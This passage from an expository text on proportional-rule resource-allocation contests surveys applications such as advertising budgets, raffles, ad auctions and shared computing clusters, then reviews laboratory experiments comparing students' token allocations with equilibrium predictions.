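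Neither result establishes that sales shares follow spending shares. The first test uses elections, where any model that allocates more money to larger states will correlate with what campaigns do. The second compares a model's conclusions with earlier findings that other models might also explain, and it concerns attraction rather than spending.

Friedman's model also does not account for risk. *Advertising Budget Allocation under Uncertainty* (1982) treats each territory's response to advertising as a probability distribution, and shows that allocating the budget based on expected sales can be quite risky. It calculates an "efficient frontier" of allocations that trade off expected profit against its variance, from which the manager can choose.

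### Markets that are useful only together

A ride-hailing company competes for both riders and drivers, and more drivers are worth little to it without riders. Similarly, a drug company has to persuade both doctors and patients. Adding up the values of separate battlefields suits these businesses poorly. Stephenson (2024), in *Multi-battle contests over complementary battlefields*, replaces the sum with

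(v_1·y_1^(−c) + … + v_n·y_n^(−c))^(−1/c),

where y_j is the player's share of battlefield j, the values add up to 1, and c measures how strongly the battlefields depend on each other. As c grows, the payoff approaches the player's smallest share. A player with no share of some battlefield gets nothing at all.

Suppose riders and drivers matter equally and c is 1. A company with half of each gets 1/2. A company with two thirds of the riders and one third of the drivers gets only 4/9, although its average share is the same. If two companies with equal budgets specialise in opposite sides under the proportional rule, so that each has two thirds of one side and one third of the other, both get 4/9 instead of 1/2, so the game is not constant-sum.

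Stephenson proves that in the only pure equilibrium both companies again spend in proportion to value, and that no other pair of allocations gives them a higher combined payoff. This holds for any sensitivity r, whereas when values are added up there is often no pure equilibrium at high r. In the earlier example with r = 2, two equal battlefields and budgets of 2 and 1, the poorer player gained by abandoning one battlefield, but in Stephenson's game doing so would reduce that player's payoff to zero.

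### Raffles with several prizes

Charity events and festivals sometimes hold a raffle in which each prize has its own basket. Players divide their tickets among the baskets, and the organiser draws one winning ticket from each. *Equilibria of Chinese Auctions* (Brânzei, Forero and colleagues, 2012) uses the traditional name for this raffle and analyses it as a game. The tickets are the budget and the prizes are the battlefields. The proportional rule is exact, because a player's chance of winning a prize equals their share of the tickets in its basket. The fixed budget is also realistic once players have their tickets, since unused tickets win nothing.

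If players can divide their tickets as finely as they like, the earlier results for many players apply, and a pure equilibrium exists as long as every player places some value on every prize.

An equilibrium may not exist if a player places no value on one of the prizes. Suppose A values two prizes at 0 and 1, B values them at 1 and 3, and each has one unit of tickets. A puts all its tickets on the second prize. B can then win the first prize with any positive amount, but has no best reply because a smaller amount always leaves more for the second prize. The same problem arises on any battlefield that the rival leaves empty.

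The organiser can solve this by putting a ticket in each basket and keeping the prize if that ticket wins. If the organiser's ticket weighs 0.01, B puts about 0.10 in the first basket and wins that prize 91 percent of the time. B no longer gains by shrinking the stake further, because B would lose the prize to the organiser too often.

Real raffle tickets are indivisible, which matters when players have only a few. Brânzei and colleagues give an example with two equally valuable prizes, where player A has three tickets and player B has one. B wants to put its ticket in the basket where A has one, for a chance of 1/2 instead of 1/3. A wants to have two tickets in B's basket, since A wins the other prize with a single ticket anyway. One of them always wants to switch, so the game has no pure equilibrium.

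The players can still randomise. If A tosses a coin to decide which basket gets two tickets, and B tosses a coin to decide where to put its only ticket, neither can gain by changing strategy. B then expects to win 5/12 of a prize. With divisible tickets, B would put half a ticket in each basket and expect to win half a prize, so the poorer player does worse with whole tickets here.

Raffles in which each player has one ticket are easier to analyse. If the players agree on the values of the prizes, a pure equilibrium exists even when some tickets weigh more than others. The players reach one by choosing in order from the heaviest ticket to the lightest, each picking the basket with the highest expected payoff at that moment, and nobody will later want to move. A pure equilibrium also exists if all tickets weigh the same but the players value the prizes differently.

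### Online advertising auctions

A typical online advertising auction sells a place on one page that one person is about to view. The highest bidder wins, often after bids are adjusted for how relevant each advertisement is. A single auction is therefore much closer to winner-takes-all than to a raffle. Unlike in both kinds of Blotto game, the losers usually pay nothing, so they can spend the money on the next auction.

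Over thousands of auctions, advertisers can win page views roughly in proportion to their spending. If two advertisers buy all the page views of some kind and pay the same average price, each one's share of the views equals its share of the spending. An advertiser who spends 600 of the 1,000 spent in total gets 60 percent of the views. A proportional result is plausible when both advertisers compete for the same audience throughout the day and use up their budgets.

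Random variation in bids can also produce the ratio. Suppose each bid is the advertiser's usual bid multiplied by an independent random factor from the same exponential distribution. By the derivation from Hirshleifer and Riley described earlier, an advertiser whose usual bid is 1.5 times the rival's wins each auction with probability 0.6. That advertiser's share of 10,000 auctions will be within one percentage point of 60 percent about 95 percent of the time. The ratio here is between usual bids, however, not amounts spent.

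The approximation fails if one advertiser consistently bids more and has enough money to keep doing so, because that advertiser then wins nearly everything. It also fails if the advertisers pay different prices, for instance because one buys cheap views late at night. Liu and colleagues mention advertising auctions as an application of the lottery game, but the model suits a month's spending over several markets better than a single auction.

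### Sharing computers

Research groups and companies often pool their machines and must decide who gets how much of each. In *A Price-Anticipating Resource Allocation Mechanism for Distributed Shared Clusters*, Feldman, Lai and Zhang (2005) study a system in which each user divides a fixed budget into bids for the machines. A user who bids 2 on a machine gets a fifth of its capacity if the bids on it total 10. The total bid on a machine acts as its price, and users take into account that their own bids raise it.

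The machines are the battlefields, and users value them differently because one may need fast processors and another a lot of memory. This is the generalized lottery game with many players. The proportional rule again holds exactly, because the system enforces it. Operating systems could already divide a processor in given proportions, which made the scheme easy to build. Feldman, Lai and Zhang (2009), in *The Proportional-Share Allocation Market for Computational Resources*, report that one such system, Tycoon, was running at HP Labs and CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, in 2008.

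Users need to know only the total bids on each machine to find their best reply. The 2005 paper gives the same ranking method and square-root formula that Kovenock and Arjona derived for two players in 2019.

A pure equilibrium exists if at least two users want each machine, which Feldman and colleagues call strong competitiveness. If only one user wants some machine, that user always prefers a smaller bid on it, as in the raffle where A has no use for the first prize. In their example of this, no equilibrium exists, pure or mixed.

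### Efficiency and envy

Feldman and colleagues measure efficiency by dividing the users' total payoff by the highest possible total, which would come from giving each machine to the user who values it most. They give every user the same budget and scale each user's values to add up to 1. Without these restrictions, efficiency could be arbitrarily low, because a rich user could take most of a machine that a poor user values far more.

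With two users, equilibrium efficiency is at least 3/4. The worst cases resemble the mirror-image game from an earlier section, in which A values two battlefields at 1 and 10 and B values them at 10 and 1. The total value is highest, at 20, when each player gets the battlefield they value more. The symmetric equilibrium achieves 92 percent of this total, and the two lopsided equilibria achieve about 82 percent.

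As preferences become more extreme, the lopsided equilibria approach 75 percent. One user gets almost all of their favourite machine with a tiny bid and uses the rest of the budget to get about half of the other user's favourite. The paper finds that such equilibria appear once a user values their favourite machine at more than 85.4 percent of the total, the same threshold derived earlier.

The guarantee weakens as the number of users grows. Zhang (2005) proves in *The efficiency and fairness of a fixed budget resource allocation game* that for m users the worst possible efficiency falls in proportion to 1/√m. The papers by Feldman and colleagues show how this happens with an example in which 110 users share 10 machines. Ten specialists each want a different machine and nothing else, and 100 generalists value all machines equally.

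In equilibrium, each specialist bids its whole budget of 1 on one machine, and the generalists spread their budgets evenly, which puts another 10 on every machine. Each specialist gets only 1/11 of the machine it needs. The specialists' payoffs add up to 10/11, and so do the generalists', for a total of about 1.8. The total would be 10 if each specialist got its whole machine. A specialist cannot show how much it needs the machine by bidding more, because everyone has the same budget and the generalists have no other use for theirs.

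The system does better on fairness. The copying argument from an earlier section shows that no user's payoff is below 1/m of their total value. Some users may still do much better than others. In one extreme case, one user gets everything they want while each of the others gets about 1/m of their total value.

Another measure is envy, meaning that a user would rather have somebody else's share of the machines. Zhang proves that in any equilibrium with equal budgets, each user values their own share at least 82.8 percent as much as they would value anyone else's. With two users there is no envy, because each gets at least half of their own total value, so the other's share is worth at most half to them.

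Some envy remains in larger groups because a user who tried to buy another's share would drive up the prices of those machines. If prices were fixed, nobody would envy anyone, since all users have the same budget and each could buy any other's share.

Feldman and colleagues simulated 100 machines with up to 250 users and found results far better than the worst cases. They drew the users' values at random, either independently or with a correlation that made users tend to like the same machines. Efficiency was about 90 percent whatever the number of users. This was about 50 percent higher with independent values, and about 30 percent higher with correlated ones, than when users bid in proportion to their own values. Each user valued their own share at least 97 percent as much as anyone else's, whereas the most efficient division left some users with nothing.

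The simulated users reached equilibrium within about five rounds by repeatedly playing their best replies, but this process does not always converge. The 2009 paper describes two users with nearly opposite preferences, and two others with tiny budgets, whose best replies cycle. The simulations also failed to converge with 20 to 40 users when each could use at most 5 machines, although efficiency stayed high.

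The assumption that more capacity is always better fits shared computing least well. Users have a limited amount of work and must copy their programs and data to each machine before using it. Their needs also change, so they may want to save money for a busier week, which the fixed-budget game does not allow.

### When unspent money keeps its value

An advertising department may lose whatever it does not spend by the end of the year, but the firm's owners could have kept the money. The same is true of raffle players who buy their tickets. Brânzei and colleagues also analyse this version, in which a player's payoff is the expected value of the prizes minus the money spent. If n players agree on the values and have enough money, it is an equilibrium for each to spend

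v_j·(n − 1)/n²

on prize j. For two players this is a quarter of the prize's value, as in the earlier example. Ten players each spend 9 percent, so together they pay 90 percent of what the prize is worth, and each expects a profit of only 1 percent.

How much a larger budget helps depends on how much is at stake. Take budgets of 60 for A and 40 for B again, and measure the prizes in the same money as the budgets:

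| Total value of the prizes | A spends | B spends | A's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 25 | 25 | 50% |
| 160 | 40 | 40 | 50% |
| 200 | 49.4 | 40 | 55% |
| 250 or more | 60 | 40 | 60% |

When the prizes are worth up to 160 in total, both players have more money than they want to spend. Between 160 and 250, B spends everything, while A stops where another unit of spending would win less than one unit of value. From 250 upwards, both spend everything, and the game is the same as Friedman's. A fixed budget is therefore a good assumption when the prizes are large compared with the players' money, even if the players could keep what they don't spend.

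Feldman and colleagues point out that the fixed-budget model can itself represent money that keeps its value when unspent. They add an imaginary machine and an imaginary user who wants only that machine and bids an enormous amount, M, on it. Every real user values the whole machine at M. A real user who bids 5 on it gets a fraction of about 5/M, which is worth almost exactly 5, so bidding on the machine is the same as keeping the money.

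Pazgal and Miller (2007) find that when advertising only shifts shares of a fixed market, a firm does better to commit to a level of sales than to an advertising budget. If a firm will spend as much as it needs to keep 60 percent of the market, its rival cannot gain customers by advertising more, and so has less reason to advertise.

Shared resources are used more efficiently if users can keep the money they don't spend, because those who need a resource most will pay more for it. *Efficiency Loss in a Network Resource Allocation Game* (Johari and Tsitsiklis, 2004) studies users who share one resource under the proportional rule and have no budget limit. Their total value is always at least 3/4 of the maximum, however many users there are. With fixed budgets, the same guarantee holds for two users but not for the 110 in the example above.

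The guarantee also depends on what users know. *On the Efficiency of the Proportional Allocation Mechanism for Divisible Resources* (Christodoulou, Sgouritsa and Tang, 2015) shows that when users are uncertain about one another's values, equilibria can be arbitrarily inefficient, even if each user's returns diminish. But if a combination of resources is never worth more than the sum of its parts, users still achieve at least half of the maximum on average.

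When users can keep unspent money but have limited budgets, total value is a poor measure of efficiency, because no market can give a resource to someone who needs it badly but cannot pay. *The efficiency of resource allocation mechanisms for budget-constrained users* (2017) therefore uses "liquid welfare", which counts each user's value only up to that user's budget. Under standard technical assumptions, no rule for allocating the resource and charging for it can guarantee more than 1/(2 − 1/n) of the maximum liquid welfare with n users. This bound is two thirds for two users and approaches one half as the number of users grows.

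## What people do in laboratory experiments

Laboratory experiments test the equilibrium predictions directly, because the experimenter sets the budgets, values and outcome rule and records every allocation. In the experiments described here, American university students divided tokens over boxes or items on a computer screen and earned small sums of money. The proportional rule determined each player's chance of winning the whole box or item.

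### Eight boxes, 200 tokens against 120

Chowdhury and colleagues recruited 128 undergraduates at Purdue University for the game with eight equal battlefields, in which A has 200 tokens and B has 120. Each student kept the same role throughout and played 15 rounds under the proportional rule and 15 under winner-takes-all. Half of the sessions started with the proportional rule and half with winner-takes-all. In four of the eight sessions, the computer drew new opponents every round. In the other four, each student always faced the same opponent.

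Players had to allocate their whole budget and could divide tokens into halves. After each round they saw both allocations and who had won each box. A box was worth 12.5 cents to A and 25 cents to B, so that both roles would earn about the same. The average payment was $25.

The payoffs, as fractions of the eight boxes, came close to the predictions derived in an earlier section:

| Rule | Player | Predicted | Observed |
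|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | A | 0.625 | 0.64 |
| Proportional | B | 0.375 | 0.36 |
| Winner-takes-all | A | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Winner-takes-all | B | 0.30 | 0.29 |

The results differ significantly between the two rules, but none differs significantly from the prediction. Chowdhury and colleagues also found that the students' pooled choices under winner-takes-all were close to what the theory predicts. Only 0.5 percent of the amounts were above 50 tokens, and B often left boxes empty.

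This match with equilibrium is unusual in contest experiments. When players can keep the money they do not spend, they nearly always spend more than in equilibrium, and so earn less. They cannot overspend in these games because the total budget is fixed.

### What individual players chose

Under the proportional rule, A should put 25 tokens on every box in every round, and B should put 15. The amounts did cluster around these numbers, but fewer than half matched them exactly:

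| | First five rounds | Last five rounds |
|---|---|---|
| A chose exactly 25 | 45% | 43% |
| B chose exactly 15 | 34% | 37% |

The spread around these amounts narrowed over the 15 rounds but stayed wide. For a typical box, the standard deviation over all rounds was about 7.5 tokens for A and 9.3 for B.

Even these matches are weak evidence that the students reasoned about their opponents. A student who ignores the opponent may well split the budget evenly over eight identical boxes, and 25 and 15 are convenient round numbers.

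Some of the unevenness came from players favoring the boxes on the left. On average, A put 103 tokens on the four left-hand boxes and 97 on the other four, and B put 62 and 58. Chowdhury and colleagues considered whether this came from reading and writing from left to right, as 90 percent of the students did, but found no link with the students' languages. A simpler possibility is that the cursor always started in the first box.

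Players also tended to favor the same boxes in consecutive rounds. When opponents changed every round, 10 extra tokens on a box in one round went with about 3.6 extra tokens on that box in the next round for A, and 2.5 for B. When opponents stayed the same, the figures were 0.8 and 1.7. Under the proportional rule, the equilibrium is to divide tokens equally among the boxes every round, so repetition is harmless in itself. These correlations, however, mean that some of the unevenness persisted from round to round.

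Under winner-takes-all, repeating an allocation is risky if the opponent can notice it, and the students seem to have understood this. With changing opponents, A kept the same amount on a box from one round to the next 52 percent of the time, and B 36 percent. With a fixed opponent, the figures were 18 and 24 percent.

Players whose opponents changed also tended to put more on a box they had just won, which Chowdhury and colleagues call the "hot box" effect. It disappeared when opponents stayed the same, and it did not occur under the proportional rule, perhaps because a win under that rule could easily be luck.

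Uneven spreading lowered payoffs under the proportional rule, in both roles and with both kinds of matching. The estimated effect was 2.2 times as large for B as for A when opponents changed, and 1.3 times as large when they did not. Theory gives a ratio of about 1.7. Moving an amount d away from the even split, up on some boxes and down on others, costs a player roughly

d²·(opponent's spending)/(combined spending)³

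per box. Combined spending is 40 in either case, but B faces an opponent who spends 25, and A faces one who spends 15.

### Why average payoffs are weak evidence

Suppose that A puts 32.5 tokens on four boxes and 17.5 on the other four, while B puts 24 on four boxes and 6 on the others. This is about as uneven as the students' choices. If the two patterns are unrelated, each combination occurs on two boxes:

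| A spends | B spends | A's chance |
|---|---|---|
| 32.5 | 24 | 0.575 |
| 32.5 | 6 | 0.844 |
| 17.5 | 24 | 0.422 |
| 17.5 | 6 | 0.745 |

A's average chance is 0.646 and B's is 0.354. These are close to the equilibrium payoffs of 0.625 and 0.375, even though neither player has chosen the equilibrium amount on any box. The observed payoffs, 0.64 and 0.36, lie between these averages and the equilibrium payoffs.

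There are two reasons for this. First, moderate unevenness lowers earnings only slightly. A's pattern would earn 0.611 against an opponent who puts 15 on every box, a loss of 2 percent, or about 1.4 cents a round. B's would earn 0.342 against an opponent who puts 25 on every box, a loss of 9 percent, or about 6.7 cents. Second, the payoffs add to one, so each player's loss is the other's gain, and when both make mistakes the losses partly cancel.

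The lottery also makes such small losses hard to notice. Even if both players split evenly, the fraction of boxes that A wins in a round has a standard deviation of 0.17. The variation in payoffs that Chowdhury and colleagues observed was no larger, so nearly all of it could have been luck. A would have to play about 150 rounds before the standard deviation of A's average result fell to the size of A's loss in the example. B would need about 26 rounds, and the students played only 15. That may be one reason they chose the exact amounts no more often at the end than at the beginning.

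Payoffs are also a poor test of strategy under winner-takes-all. As shown earlier, every allocation that uses the full budget and puts at most 50 tokens on a box earns the same against the equilibrium mixture. Casella, Laslier and Macé (2017), in *Democracy for Polarized Committees*, report a similar result for a related game where committee members divide a fixed budget of votes over several issues. The minority won as often as theory predicts, although the voters did not follow the equilibrium strategies.

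When all boxes are alike, average allocations are also a weak test of the equilibrium prediction. A player who spends 200 tokens on eight boxes averages 25 per box however unevenly the tokens are divided, so only the spread and any preference for particular boxes are informative. Boxes of different value allow a stricter test, because the equilibrium is then not an even split.

### Total value or a majority

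Duffy and Matros ran an experiment with 144 students at the University of Pittsburgh. Each student had 120 tokens to divide over four items. The items were worth 35, 30, 25 and 10 points for half of the students, and 45, 25, 20 and 10 for the other half. Each student played 20 rounds under the total-value objective and 20 under the majority objective. Some started with one objective and some with the other, and they learned of the change only when it happened.

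At the end, the computer picked one round from each half for payment. Under the total-value objective, a point was worth 20 cents. Under the majority objective, the player who won more than half of the points got $20 and the other got nothing.

Spending should be proportional to value under the total-value objective and to the Banzhaf index under the majority objective. The table compares these predictions with the average allocations over all 20 rounds:

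| Item values | Objective | Predicted | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35, 30, 25, 10 | Total value | 42, 36, 30, 12 | 44.6, 39.7, 27.7, 8.0 |
| 35, 30, 25, 10 | Majority | 40, 40, 40, 0 | 34.7, 45.1, 35.9, 4.3 |
| 45, 25, 20, 10 | Total value | 54, 30, 24, 12 | 60.1, 31.8, 19.1, 9.0 |
| 45, 25, 20, 10 | Majority | 60, 20, 20, 20 | 58.9, 22.7, 19.4, 18.9 |

The averages are close to the predictions, but in every row at least one differs significantly. In the last row, only the average for the item worth 25 does, and that difference is no longer significant in the last five rounds.

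The tokens students put on the item worth 10 points are the clearest evidence that they adjusted to the objective, since the item's value never changed. In the first set the item can never decide a majority, and students put 4.3 tokens on it under the majority objective. In the second set it is pivotal as often as the items worth 25 and 20, and they put 18.9 on it. Under the total-value objective, where the prediction is 12 in both sets, they put 8.0 and 9.0 on it, an insignificant difference.

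Students adjusted only partly when the objective changed from a majority to total value. Spending on the item worth 45 should have fallen from 60 to 54, but the average rose slightly. Spending on the item worth 20 should have risen by 4 but hardly changed. The other six averages moved in the predicted direction. Students put something on the item that could never matter in 57 percent of cases, and still did so in 54 percent of cases in the last five rounds.

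Under the majority objective, the students with the first set of values also favoured the item worth 30 over those worth 35 and 25, although all three are equally pivotal. Duffy and Matros suggest these students may have expected their opponents to go for the most or the least valuable of the three.

These errors, too, only slightly reduce a player's chance of winning. A player who used the average allocation for the first set (34.7, 45.1, 35.9 and 4.3) against an opponent who played 40, 40, 40 and 0 would win a majority 48.4 percent of the time.

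Students' choices again varied widely around the averages. The share that exactly matched the prediction ranged from 1 to 43 percent, depending on the item. Students favored round numbers. Only 1 percent chose the predicted 54 tokens for the item worth 45, but 9 percent chose 54 or 55, and 31 percent chose the predicted 30 for the item worth 25. The highest share, 43 percent, was for putting nothing on the worthless item.

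Individual choices were closer to equilibrium under the total-value objective. Duffy and Matros measured each allocation's average squared distance from the equilibrium allocation. For the first set of values, they estimated this distance at about 300 under the majority objective and 180 under the total-value objective. For the second set, the estimates were about 400 and 210. Duffy and Matros suggest that students find it easier to spend in proportion to value than to work out which items are pivotal. Students who were far from equilibrium under one objective also tended to be far from it under the other, with a correlation of about 0.5. Choices moved towards equilibrium only slowly with experience.

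The order of the items on the screen made a small difference, always less than 5 tokens. When the list ran from least to most valuable, students tended to put more on the valuable items at the end. In the eight-box experiment, students put more on the first boxes, so the two experiments do not show a general preference for one end of the list.

### The best reply to average behaviour

Duffy and Matros report that the equilibrium allocation was the best reply to the average allocation in all four cases. For the total-value objective, the average allocation was 44.6, 39.7, 27.7 and 8.0. The best-reply formula then gives 42.2, 36.1, 30.1 and 11.7, which is almost exactly the equilibrium allocation.

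This result comes more from the game than from the students. With equal budgets, the players match each other's spending on every battlefield in equilibrium, and small departures by the rival then barely change the best reply, as the formula in the section on known allocations implies. The equilibrium allocation is therefore good advice against such opponents, but the result is little evidence that people follow it.

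### Boxes that stand out

Under the total-value objective, subjects on average gave the most valuable item more than its proportional share and the least valuable item less. Chowdhury, Kovenock and colleagues (2021), in *Focality and Asymmetry in Multi-battle Contests*, examine this tendency in an experiment where one box stands out.

Pairs of players divided tokens over four boxes under the proportional rule for 20 rounds, with changing opponents. The screen showed the boxes in a new random order every round so that no box could benefit from its position, and position had no effect in the data. In the basic version, each player had 200 tokens and each box was worth 15 points. In a second version, one box contained a black circle and the others a white one, which did not affect payoffs. In a third version, one box was worth 16.5 points and the others 14.5, and in a fourth, one was worth 13.5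 and the others 15.5.

Here is what players put on the target box, which is the one that stands out or, in the basic version, one of four identical boxes:

| Target box | Predicted | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Same as the others | 50 | 51.4 |
| Black circle | 50 | 54.6 |
| Worth more | 55 | 63.4 |
| Worth less | 45 | 38.6 |

All the averages except the one for identical boxes differ significantly from the prediction. When Chowdhury and colleagues repeated the first three versions with 200 tokens for one player and 160 for the other, they found the same pattern. The players with more tokens put 26 percent of their budget on the box with the black circle (the prediction is 25 percent) and 33 percent on the more valuable box (the prediction is 27.5 percent).

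Value affects allocations more than colour does, and for longer. In the last ten rounds with equal budgets, the more valuable box still got 63.4 tokens on average. The box with the black circle got 52.8, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 48 to 57, which includes the prediction of 50.

In the version with identical boxes, players cannot tell the boxes apart because they look the same and change places every round. Whatever strategy players use, they put a quarter of the budget on any given box on average. This version is a useful check on the experiment. Chowdhury and colleagues interpret it as support for the equilibrium, but an average of about 50 does not show that anyone split evenly.

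The payoffs suggest that many did not. From each player's spending on the target box, Chowdhury and colleagues estimate that players in this version earned on average 0.59 points less than the equilibrium payoff of 30 against an opponent who split evenly. A player who tossed a coin each round to put either 26 or 74 tokens in that box, and split the rest evenly, would lose about as much. The average losses were nearly the same with the black circle (0.61) and with the more valuable box (0.60).

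Extra spending on the box that stands out therefore accounts for little of what players lose. Someone who always puts 63.4 tokens on the more valuable box and splits the rest evenly loses about 0.06 points against an equilibrium opponent. At 5 cents per point, that is about a third of a cent in a round that counts for payment.

The extra spending is still hard to explain as a strategic response to the opponent. If the opponent puts somewhat too much on one box, the best reply is to put slightly less there than in equilibrium. The observed average for the black circle would make sense as a best reply only if a player expected the opponent to put more than 80 percent of the budget on that box, and fewer than one choice in 200 was that extreme.

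Chowdhury and colleagues suggest that people may get extra satisfaction from winning a box that stands out, or less satisfaction from winning one that is worth less. They also consider whether players accept any allocation close enough to the best, but this does not explain why players spend too little on a box of lower value, since in that version of the game moderate overspending on the box lowers expected earnings less than underspending does.

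### When one success is enough

People can stray much further from equilibrium when they have a different objective. In *The attack and defense of weakest-link networks* (Kovenock, Roberson and Sheremeta, 2018), an attacker needs to win only one of four targets, while a defender must hold all of them, as with a computer network that fails if any part of it does. There is no fixed budget, and players lose the tokens they spend and keep the rest. The prize was worth 200 tokens to the defender and either 40 or 80 to the attacker. The 96 students, again at Purdue, played both roles.

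Under the proportional rule, the attacker should spread spending across the targets because returns diminish on each one. With a prize of 40, in equilibrium the defender spends 16.1 on each target and the attacker spends 3.2, which gives the attacker a 52 percent chance of winning at least one target. Spending the same total on a single target would give the attacker a 44 percent chance.

Yet the students attacked at most one target more than half of the time, and attacked all four much less often:

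| Prize for the attacker | No target or one | All four |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 54% | 24% |
| 80 | 51% | 32% |

Kovenock and colleagues suggest that attackers find it natural to aim for just one target because one success is enough. Under winner-takes-all, where attacking at most one target is the equilibrium strategy, attackers did so 89 and 81 percent of the time. This habit therefore fits the theory well under winner-takes-all but poorly under the proportional rule.

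Attacking a single target seems to earn less than attacking all four, but the size of the difference depends on which attackers are counted. Kovenock and colleagues paired attackers' choices with randomly drawn defenders' choices, leaving out attackers who spent more than twice the equilibrium amount. Attacks on a single target earned 3.83 tokens on average with the smaller prize and 23.39 with the larger one, while attacks on all four earned 6.66 and 29.47. When they included the heavy spenders, who were more likely to attack every target, the difference almost disappeared.

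As predicted, defenders covered all four targets most of the time, but they spread their tokens unevenly. Under the proportional rule, both sides also spent 21 to 47 percent more than predicted on average. With the larger prize, for example, defenders spent 19.3 tokens per target instead of the predicted 13.1. Both sides therefore earned less than predicted, whereas in the fixed-budget games one player's shortfall was always the other's gain.
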